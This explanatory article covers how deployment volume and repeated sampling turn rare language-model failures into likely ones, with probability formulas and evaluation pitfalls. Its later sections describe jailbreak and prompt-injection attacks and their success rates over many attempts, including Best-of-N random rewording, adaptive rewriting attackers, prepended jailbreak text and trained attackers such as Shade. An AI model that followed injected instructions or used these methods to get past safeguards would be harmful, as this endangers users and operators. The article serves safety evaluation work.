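# How deployment scale and repeated sampling turn rare AI failures into near-certain ones

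## How does a tiny failure rate add up over billions of queries?

Large language models are the text-writing programs behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Developers train them to be helpful but to avoid certain things, such as giving working instructions for a poison or, where the model can run commands on a computer, taking an action that nobody authorised. The training is imperfect, so a small share of answers still goes wrong. How much that share matters depends on how many answers the model gives. A model that fails once in a million answers will almost certainly pass a test of a thousand questions, but it will fail thousands of times a day in a product that answers billions of questions daily.

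Safety researchers treat this as a mismatch between the scale of testing and use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries (single inputs to the model) and daily use at billions. The same mismatch helps an attacker, who can repeat a forbidden request until the model complies.

### Why the same query gets different answers

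A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores to probabilities, picks the next token at random according to them, and repeats the process with that token added to the text. This is called sampling. Two runs on the same query tend to pick different tokens early on, and because each later choice depends on the text so far, the answers can end up quite different.

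A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each choice of token. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is e^(z_i/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose for simplicity that a reply to a harmful request can open only with a refusal or with compliance, and that at temperature 1 the probabilities are 99.9% and 0.1%. The odds of refusal are then 999 to 1, and at temperature T they become 999^(1/T) to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds are about 998,000 to 1, so the chance of compliance is about one in a million. At temperature 2 they are about 32 to 1, and the chance of compliance is about 3%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software takes the most probable token every time. Engineers call this greedy decoding, and it gives the same answer to the same query on every run, apart from the effects of small rounding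 differences in the hardware.

Unless the software cuts off the least likely tokens, as some does, every possible answer has a probability above zero, and a single answer reveals little about the unlikely ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without wording designed to get around the safety training. For each request, they collected one greedy answer and then 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.0. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests and at least one harmful sampled answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

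Those percentages deserve some caution because a program decided which answers were harmful, and its errors also accumulate over repeated samples. If it wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless answers, then with 10,000 samples per query it would flag 63% of the queries that had produced no harmful answers. Still, the direction of the result is what we would expect from the sampling procedure.

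### Two failure probabilities

Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is specific to the query's exact wording. Anyone with access to the model can estimate it by sampling many answers and counting how many show the behaviour, though a very small probability takes many more samples to estimate. Under greedy decoding, the probability can only be 0 or 1.

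The per-query failure rate is the share of single queries, drawn from a given population, whose answers show the unwanted behaviour. It equals the average elicitation probability across that population. A rate of one in a million could mean that every query has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, or that one query in a million fails every time and the rest never do. A developer who only counts failures in ordinary traffic sees the same total in both cases.

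A failure rate should be reported with the kind of queries it covers, because it can only be multiplied by a number of queries of the same kind. Safety tests often consist entirely of harmful requests, while most real messages are harmless. Suppose a model fails on one harmful request in 1,000, and one real message in 10,000 is such a request. The failure rate over all messages is then one in 10 million, so multiplying the test rate by all traffic would overstate the number of failures by a factor of 10,000. Jones and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that the two can differ in practice, and that real queries may be more dangerous.

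### From one answer to many

Let p be the per-query failure rate and n the number of queries, each drawn independently from the population and answered once. One answer is free of failure with probability 1 − p. Two answers are both free of it with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n answers with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

When the queries are already fixed and have different elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. Averaged over independent draws from the population of queries, this equals 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the mean elicitation probability. Both formulas assume independence, meaning that one outcome carries no information about the next, and this assumption can fail.

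For small p there is a handier version. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so (1 − p)^n is very nearly e^(−np), and the chance of at least one failure is about

1 − e^(−np)

The approximation is very accurate in the range that matters here. With p at one in 10,000 and n at 10,000, the exact and approximate formulas both give 63.2%. Under the approximation, the risk depends only on the product np, so a failure rate ten times lower with ten times the traffic leaves the risk unchanged.

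That product, np, is the expected number of failures, meaning the average count over many repetitions of the same deployment. People easily confuse it with the probability of at least one failure. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They correctly conclude that the model would produce one harmful output a day on average, but their formula sets the probability of at least one equal to np, which is 1. The actual probability is 63%. About 37% of days would have no harmful outputs, another 37% would have exactly one, and the remaining 26% would have two or more. np is a good approximation of the probability only when it is well below 1. At np = 0.1, the actual probability is 9.5%, which is close enough for most purposes.

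As queries increase, the probability of at least one failure levels off just under 100%, while the expected number of failures keeps rising in proportion to traffic. If one query in a million fails on average, going from 5 million queries to 3 billion raises the probability from 99.3% to practically 100% and the expected number from 5 to 3,000. When each failure does modest damage, the expected number is the better measure, and cutting the failure rate tenfold cuts the expected damage tenfold. The probability matters more when a single failure would be a disaster, and the same cut may barely change it. At 3 billion queries, cutting the rate from one in a million to one in 10 million still leaves 300 expected failures and a probability that rounds to 100%.

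Solving the formula for n gives the number of queries at which the chance of at least one failure reaches q: n = −ln(1 − q)/p. That chance reaches 50% after 0.69/p queries, 95% after 3/p and 99% after 4.6/p. For a failure rate of one in a million, these are about 690,000, 3 million and 4.6 million queries.

### What current volumes do to small rates

Companies publish user numbers more readily than query counts. In August 2025, when OpenAI expected to reach 700 million weekly users, it said that users were sending ChatGPT more than three billion messages a day, according to Samaa TV. There seems to be no newer official daily count. *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, from the marketing site Superlines, lists 2.5 billion, from July 2025, as the latest figure.

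Use has grown since then. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT. If each of them sent as many messages as the average weekly user did in August 2025, a little over four a day, they would send about 4.3 billion messages a day. That estimate may well be low, because Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*, reports OpenAI's finding that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after joining.

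Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Google does not give a daily query count for the app, but it reports a volume of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day, for the interfaces that other companies' software uses to call its models. Assuming an average of 5,000 tokens per query, that would be around nine billion queries a day.

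The table below uses the published figure of three billion messages a day, so its daily and yearly entries underestimate the failures for ChatGPT alone. Each cell gives the expected number of failures, followed in brackets by the chance of at least one failure if that chance is below 99.9%.

| Per-query failure rate | Test of 1,000 queries | One message from each of 1 billion users | One day (3 billion messages) | One year (1.1 trillion messages) |
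|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 (9.5%) | 100,000 | 300,000 | 110 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 (1%) | 10,000 | 30,000 | 11 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001 (0.1%) | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 (0.01%) | 100 | 300 | 110,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.00001 (0.001%) | 10 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 (0.0001%) | 1 (63%) | 3 (95%) | 1,100 |

At three billion messages a day, ChatGPT receives about 35,000 a second, so a test of 1,000 queries equals about three hundredths of a second of traffic. A failure that occurs in one in a million queries would have a 99% chance of appearing at least once within a little over two minutes.

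It also takes a smaller increase in queries than intuition might suggest to make a very unlikely failure nearly certain. For a failure rate p, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1% when n is 0.01/p and 99% when n is 4.6/p, about 460 times as many queries. A day of ChatGPT use involves three million times as many queries as a 1,000-query test, so any failure rate between one in 100,000 and about one in 650 million has at most a 1% chance of appearing in the test and at least a 99% chance of appearing on the first day. Larger tests narrow this range but don't eliminate it, and measuring the failure rates within it requires more than running additional queries.

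At the same query volume, a system would need a failure rate of about one in 4.3 billion to have an even chance of getting through one day without a failure, and about one in 1.6 trillion to have an even chance of getting through a year. Nobody expects rates that low for common faults such as a wrong date, so these figures are alarming only for behaviour that should never happen.

Growth in traffic can outweigh improvements in the model. The token volume Rijo reports for Google's interfaces is more than four times the 7 billion a minute of a year earlier. If the failure rate per token had fallen by three quarters over that year, with the same mix of uses, total failures would still have risen slightly.

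### Long agent runs

Counting messages also leaves out a growing part of what models do. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. One message from a user can start a run of hundreds or thousands of steps. If each of s steps independently has the same probability p of a serious error, the chance of at least one in the run is 1 − (1 − p)^s. With p at one in 10,000 and a run of 1,000 steps, that is 9.5%, the same as in the first cell of the table. A company that started 10,000 such runs a day would generate 10 million steps, and about 950 of the runs would contain a serious error.

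Work of this type already makes up a large share of some workloads. Abdullahi reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, accounts for 99.8% of weekly output tokens inside the company, and Rijo quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describing Gemini app users making "complex, multi-step agentic queries". Neither statement gives a number of steps, but they suggest that a daily message count increasingly understates n.

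Steps in an agent's run are less independent than messages from unrelated users. An agent may notice and fix an early mistake, or base all its later steps on it. The formula therefore gives a first estimate for agents, and it makes sense to count only errors that later steps cannot undo, such as deleting a database or sending a payment.

### Many users or one persistent attacker

n can be large because many people each send a few ordinary queries, or because one person who wants a forbidden answer keeps trying. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the work by Jones and colleagues, gives an example that fits the second case. A jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safety training, might fail thousands of times in testing but succeed after a million attempts in real use.

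The risk to an ordinary user stays small. Someone who sends four or five messages a day sends around 1,600 a year, so at a failure rate of one in a million, they have about a 0.16% chance of seeing any failure that year. The company running the service sees 3,000 failures a day. An attacker who automates a million attempts can expect one failure on average, without needing anyone else's traffic.

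For ordinary use, the per-query failure rate is enough to predict the expected number of failures, because that total depends only on the average. An attacker has one particular request in mind, so the relevant figure is the elicitation probability of that request, or of whichever rewording works best, and the average can be a badly misleading guide to it. Suppose every request has an elicitation probability of one in a million. An attacker then needs about 690,000 attempts for an even chance of success, whatever the request. Now suppose instead that one request in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 1% and all the others have zero. The average is still one in a million, and ordinary traffic still produces 3,000 failures a day. But an attacker with one of those 1% requests needs only 69 attempts for an even chance, while an attacker with any other request will never succeed.

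Ordinary use and attacks also differ in what counts as a bad outcome. Across ordinary users the failures add up, and the operator can reasonably ask how many there were and how much harm each one did. An attacker needs only one answer that works, so a model that refused 999,999 times out of a million has still failed to stop that attacker. The attacker can also learn from each refusal and change the wording, which ordinary users rarely have reason to do. The operator can adapt too, by responding to a run of suspicious requests from one account, but when failures are scattered over a billion accounts it has no one in particular to watch.

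## When does the simple formula give the wrong answer?

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes a single failure rate and independent outcomes, and neither assumption holds for real models. This barely affects the answer in some uses of the formula but makes it wrong by a factor of a hundred or more in others.

### Unequal failure rates

Requests differ enormously in how likely they are to go wrong, yet for ordinary traffic this hardly matters. Suppose n fixed queries have small elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each one once. The exponential approximation still works, with the sum of the probabilities in place of np, so the chance of at least one failure is about

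1 − e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ))

Only the sum of the queries' failure probabilities matters. A thousand queries with a one-in-1,000 chance of failure each add as much to that sum as a million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each.

The approximation becomes inaccurate when some of the failure probabilities are large. If a fixed set of a million queries contains one that always fails and the rest never do, the failure probabilities sum to 1 and the approximation gives a 63% chance of at least one failure, but the true chance is 100%. If the million queries are instead drawn at random from a huge population in which one query in a million always fails, 63% is right, because the draws may include none of the queries that fail.

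Resampling (generating a new answer to the same request) is different because all the attempts share one elicitation probability. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at request i succeeds as 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k, then average over requests. Averaging the rates before applying the formula gives a different result.

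Two hypothetical populations of requests can have the same average elicitation probability, one in a million, but spread it differently across requests. In population A, every request has a probability of one in a million. In population B, one request in 1,000 is vulnerable, with a probability of one in 1,000, and the rest never fail.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one failure in A | Chance of at least one failure in B |
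|---|---|---|
| One answer to each of a million different requests | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 answers to one vulnerable request | (no request stands out) | 99.995% |
| 10,000 answers to one of the other requests | 1% | 0% |
| 10,000 answers to one request picked at random | 1% | 0.1% |

In the last row, B comes out ten times safer than A, even though the expected number of failures is 0.01 in both. A has a 1% chance of failing, almost always just once. B has a 0.1% chance that the chosen request is vulnerable, and a vulnerable request fails about ten times, although an attacker needs only one failure. Whenever failure rates differ between requests, the formula with the average rate overstates the share of requests that fail at least once in k retries, even though it understates the risk for the most vulnerable ones.

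Real models look much more like B. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. With five answers per prompt, 7.50% of answers were unsafe and 771 prompts failed, meaning they produced at least one unsafe answer. In a separate run with 150 answers per prompt, the unsafe share was almost the same, 7.54%, but 1,554 prompts failed. If every prompt had shared the average rate, about 1,840 would have failed within five answers and practically all 5,694 within 150. For another small model, Gemma 3n E4B, 0.63% of answers were unsafe and 290 prompts failed within 150 answers, compared with about 3,500 if every prompt had shared the average rate.

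The program that labelled these answers agreed with a human grader on only 80% of a sample of 200. Random mislabelling can't explain the pattern, because it would scatter false failures over many prompts and make the rates look more equal than they are. The program could explain part of the pattern if it consistently misjudged certain prompts. Still, the content of a prompt does seem to matter. Of the prompts that had passed the five-answer test with Qwen, 16.0% failed in the longer run. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a predictor on the short test alone, and 40.8% of the prompts in the tenth it ranked riskiest failed.

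### Failures with a common cause

Failures are not independent when one fault affects many queries at once. Suppose the per-query failure rate is still one in a million, but failures come in bursts of 100, as they might if a faulty update ran briefly on one server. A million queries still produce one failure on average, but now there is a 1% chance of 100 failures and a 99% chance of none. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be 63%.

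If failures come in bursts of size b, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is about 1 − e^(−np/b), where p is the average failure rate per query. Bursts therefore barely reduce this chance once traffic is large enough. At three billion queries a day, the same system would have about 30 bursts of 100 failures daily, and a day without failures would remain practically impossible. But the daily count would vary much more, usually staying within about 1,100 of its average of 3,000, compared with about 110 if failures were independent.

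The expected number of failures is np whether or not the failures are independent, because expected values always add. The probability of at least one failure can be as low as p, if all n queries fail together or not at all, but it never exceeds np. So np is a safe upper limit on that probability when we don't know how the failures are related.

Bursts also make a test that finds no failures less reassuring. At a rate of one in a million, three million independent queries have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. If failures came in bursts of 100 at the same average rate, the same test would find nothing 97% of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats independence as an approximation because shared model state, temporary server effects and rate limiting could link repeated answers. It warns that error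 bars based on this approximation may be too narrow.

Anthropic had a common-cause fault in August 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company's own account, reports that a routing error at first sent 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A change in how the company spread the load then raised the share to 16% at the peak on August 31. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages were likely to reach the same wrong server. InfoQ (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in this period and reports that heavy load caused none of them. The fault produced poor answers rather than dangerous ones, but a formula with a fixed p and independent retries would still have been wrong, because the misrouting rate rose twentyfold within weeks and a user who tried again probably met the same fault.

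Common causes have the opposite effect when safety depends on several layers not all failing together, because they make a joint failure more likely. If a model and a separate filter each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same request one time in a million. But if one dangerous request in 10,000 is worded in a way that gets past both, the combined rate is at least a hundred times higher. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal Nuclear Safety, reports such failures in virtually all complex systems that rely on redundancy and counts them among the major contributors to risk at nuclear power plants.

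In a long conversation or agent run, one error can also cause the next, because the model reads its own earlier steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning and reports that Gemma3 12B carried out long tasks more accurately when it could see only its most recent turns, and so fewer of its past mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes the evidence that larger models have the same problem, but that it goes away when a model reasons at length before answering.

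Self-conditioning changes the number of errors in a run more than the chance of having any. Until the first error, the history contains no mistake that could cause another. The formula therefore still gives the right chance of an error-free run if p is the error rate on steps with a clean history and doesn't change as the run gets longer. In a run of 1,000 steps where p is one in 10,000 and the error rate rises to one in 100 after the first error, the chance of at least one error is 9.5%, the same as without self-conditioning, but the average number of errors is 0.58 instead of 0.1. An evaluator who counted every error in such runs would measure an average rate of 5.8 per 10,000 steps, and using that rate as p would give a 44% chance of at least one error.

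### Requests that can never fail

For most requests in population B, the elicitation probability is exactly zero, so no number of attempts will elicit the behaviour. A probability can be exactly zero when something other than chance rules the behaviour out. For example, an agent with no access to a payment system cannot send a payment, whatever text it writes.

Sampling settings can also reduce a token's probability to zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps only the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) checked human-written text against five open models and found that keeping only the top 50 tokens would have made about 8% of the writers' choices impossible. Temperature alone makes improbable tokens rarer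 but never removes them.

If a reply opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time and with compliance 0.1% of the time, a 95% cutoff leaves only the refusal. The model might still refuse first and comply a sentence later, or comply when the request is worded differently, and anyone who runs an open model can turn the cutoff off.

Even without a cutoff, some probabilities are too small to matter in practice. At 1.1 trillion messages a year, a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ per message would occur about once every 90 million years.

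Tests cannot distinguish a failure rate of zero from a small one. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that counting failures directly cannot measure rates below one divided by the number of samples. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, 82% of the harmful requests elicited no harmful answer from Olmo-3-7B in 10,000 samples of each. A request with a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer on each sample would still elicit none in 10,000 samples 90% of the time.

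An estimate of zero also applies only to the exact wording tested. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 plain rewordings, not designed to trick the model being tested, of each of 309 requests. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated Qwen2.5-7B's elicitation probability at 0.0 for the original wording and 14% for the most harmful rewording. For Phi-4, the estimate on the same question rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Each rewording can have a different elicitation probability, so a zero for the original offers little protection against an attacker who rephrases.

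A crude judge (the person or program that decides what counts as a failure) can make the opposite mistake and find failures where there are none. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes sampling 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests. Every request got at least one answer that contained none of the refusal phrases on a list, but some of the inspected answers were incoherent text that merely contained words from the request. The paper suggests that safety training may make harmful answers improbable without ruling them out, which is plausible, but a missing refusal phrase is poor evidence for it.

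### Repeated attempts that are not new attempts

Sending a request 100 times doesn't guarantee 100 independent draws. If an attacker retries within one conversation, the earlier refusals become part of the input and change the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, even a fresh conversation with the same wording should give the same answer.

On real servers, answers to the same prompt can vary slightly even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large Qwen model, given the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that order varied with the number of requests the server was handling. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace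 as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout. Variation this small and this late seems unlikely to turn many refusals into compliance.

Even at a temperature above zero, repeated runs can give the same answer. The random choices come from a number generator, which can make the same choices every time if it starts from the same value, called the seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that lets users set a seed for each request to get repeatable answers.

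Testing software may also save an answer and return it when the same request comes in again. According to *Caching*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool Inspect, when caching is on, the tool by default keeps separate saved answers for each pass through a test. If a user turns that separation off, 100 passes could amount to one attempt and 99 copies of its answer.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found a fault of this sort in part of their own experiment. They had sent each fixed prompt 100 times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the 100 attempts were one attempt repeated, with small differences from the server. Each answer was genuine, so nobody could have spotted the fault by reading them. They now recommend counting the distinct responses to each request, taking the median over all requests and dividing it by N, the number of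 attempts. A value of 1 means that no two responses were the same, and 1/N means that all of them were. After they raised the temperature to 1.0 and repeated the experiment, the main results scored between 0.97 and 1.00. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a similar check, which found 100 distinct answers out of 100 for every combination of prompt and temperature.

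Zhang and colleagues treat a low score as a warning rather than an error, because a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same stock refusal each time. A high score also needs care, because it depends on N. The 1,000 Feynman answers score 0.08, but ten of them picked at random would score far higher, because even the most common text made up less than 8% of them. Checking how early the answers start to differ would catch that case.

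## How much does an attacker gain by trying again?

The simplest attack on a language model is to send the same harmful request again and again, each time in a new conversation. The resampling experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how far this can go. Their five models differed widely in how many of the 313 harmful requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
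|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repetition multiplied the number of successful requests by between 6 and about 60. For Olmo-3-7B, it raised the count from one request to 56.

Part of the increase may come from the sampling settings. The middle column uses greedy decoding and the right-hand column uses temperature 1.0, and a single sampled answer might be harmful more often than a greedy one. But repetition probably explains most of the increase, because the number of successful requests kept growing for every model as the researchers drew more samples.

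Anyone can download these five models and weaken their refusals directly, as Angell and colleagues did in another part of their work. Resampling matters more when a company keeps the model on its own servers and an attacker can only send it messages.

### Changing the wording a little each time

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested a persistent attacker mainly against commercial models of that kind. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. For each attempt, a program made small random changes to how the request was typed, leaving it readable, and sent it to the model. The model GPT-4o then judged whether the attempt had worked. The program repeated this until an attempt worked or it had made N attempts, with N as high as 10,000. The attack success rate after N attempts, or ASR@N, is the share of requests for which at least one attempt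 succeeded.

A single plain request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, succeeded for 0.6% of the requests, which is one out of 159. With 100 varied attempts per request the success rate was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none of the plain requests and about half of them after 10,000 varied attempts. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. They do show how unevenly the gains arrive:

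| Attempts per request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41.2% ($14) | 49.4% ($9) | 11.1% ($34) |
| 1,000 | 62.7% ($135) | 74.4% ($87) | 29.6% ($343) |
| 10,000 | 78.0% ($1,352) | 88.7% ($866) | 49.7% ($3,428) |

The costs in brackets include the judging model's fees and seem to cover all 159 requests. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first 100 attempts per request succeeded on 41% of requests and cost $14. Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 raised the success rate by 15 percentage points and added about $1,200 to the cost. The costs for short runs may be too low. The program stops retrying a request once it has succeeded, so the early rounds involve the most requests and should cost the most, but the listed costs rise almost in proportion to the number of attempts.

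In this attack, both the wording of the request and the sampling of the answer are random. To separate their effects, Hughes and colleagues also sent each request 500 times without changing it. At temperature 1, the varied attempts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as the unchanged ones, depending on the model. At temperature 0, resending the unchanged request brought almost no improvement across 500 attempts, as expected from greedy decoding, except with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

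Varied requests still worked at temperature 0. The success rate after 10,000 attempts was 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1 for Claude 3 Opus, and 27.7 points lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro. At temperature 0, each wording either always works or never does, so the attacker keeps changing the wording to find one that works. The attack therefore still mostly works when an operator removes the randomness from the model's answers.

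When Hughes and colleagues resent successful prompts, the prompts produced harmful answers only about 20% of the time, according to their summary. Their detailed breakdown gives 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. For text, the rate ranged from about 15% for the two Gemini models to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They conclude that the attack exploits randomness rather than finding reliable patterns.

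Luck can be only part of the explanation. The plain requests almost never worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so wordings that work 46% of the time are much more effective than the originals. The attack seems to find wordings with a higher elicitation probability, one of which then succeeds by chance. Even a wording that works one time in five is reliable enough for an attacker, because it has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten more tries.

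### Success by number of attempts on newer models

Developers now publish some results by number of attempts in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Most of these results concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. If the attack works, the agent follows the instruction as though its user had given it. The attacker can repeat the attack by sending one email to a thousand people whose agents read their mail.

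The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's test results for the model, which Anthropic released in late 2025. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. VentureBeat reports that when the next version, Opus 4.6, worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

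In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports much lower rates on a newer Gray Swan test. The test has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models in public red-teaming competitions, where participants try to break models. The table compares these results with the success rates we would expect if attempts were independent and every target failed at the average single-attempt rate.

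| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Expected with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | practically 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

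For the three newest models in the table, 15 attempts succeeded about 10 to 12 times as often as one, so the one-attempt rate alone understates a persistent attacker's chance of success about tenfold. When a model resists almost every attack, each extra attempt adds nearly as much to that chance as the first. Over 100 or 200 attempts, though, the measured rates fall well short of the equal-rate calculation, because some targets are much harder to break than others.

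The table doesn't measure progress from one model to the next, because the tests differ. Comparisons between companies need care even within the newer test, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but apparently tested other companies' models as the public receives them. Attackers had a 9.2% success rate after 15 attempts against the strongest competitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% against most others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

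Some published success rates are shares of individual attempts, though they can be mistaken for the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds. On a page about browser agents, Anthropic describes an attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment and reports that 1.4% of all attacks worked against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. If every environment had the same 1.4% rate and the attempts were independent, the attacker would succeed at least once in about 76% of environments. If all the successes came from one or two environments, that figure would be far lower. We can't tell from the average which case is closer to the truth.

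### Attackers who learn from earlier attempts

An adaptive attacker, who uses the model's previous answers to choose the next attempt, needs fewer attempts than one who retries blindly.

The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) ran two kinds of automated attack on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Fixed templates, such as putting the request in code or wrapping it in a role-play, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the successes came from attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after each refusal. Those successes usually came within the first one or two rewrites, and further rewrites added little.

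Those 50,000 attempts covered thousands of different requests, so they don't show what would happen if someone tried a single request 10,000 times. They do suggest that simple, widely shared disguises no longer work well on leading models. The early successes of the adaptive attacks show that an attacker with a better method may not need many attempts.

Human insight can have the same effect. Hughes and colleagues made up to 6,000 varied attempts per request against Cygnet, a Gray Swan model with extra defences, and succeeded on 5% of requests. The rate rose to 67% after they guessed how one of the defences might work and changed the model's standing instructions accordingly.

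An attacker can need far fewer attempts if they also put an existing jailbreak text in front of each request. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this text alone worked on only 6.3% of the requests. Combined with random variation, it worked on 74% within a few hundred attempts per request, while random variation alone needed 6,000 to reach the same rate.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has a more recent comparison. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, called Shade, on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer ones. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions were tested on the same models and scenarios, so the difference between the two halves of this table comes from the attacker. All results are for models that reason before acting, without the filters Anthropic can add to detect injected instructions.

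| Model | Older Shade: attempts that worked | Older Shade: scenarios broken | Stronger Shade: attempts that worked | Stronger Shade: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

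Better training raised Shade's success rate per attempt against Opus 5 about 34-fold. An attacker using the older Shade needed repeated attempts to break most scenarios, but one or two attempts would usually be enough with the stronger version.

The gap between a fixed set of attacks and a trained attacker is also large. In coding scenarios, the competition attacks had a success rate of only 0.3% against Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts, while the older Shade succeeded in 31 of its 40 scenarios. The scenarios and numbers of attempts differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to training. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported a related problem at OpenAI, whose latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests, leaving little room to measure further improvement. OpenAI trained its own attacking model,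 also called GPT-Red, to find weaknesses that those tests no longer reveal.

The Shade results come from conditions that unusually favour the attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it later attacked, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system. Real attackers also risk detection each time they try.

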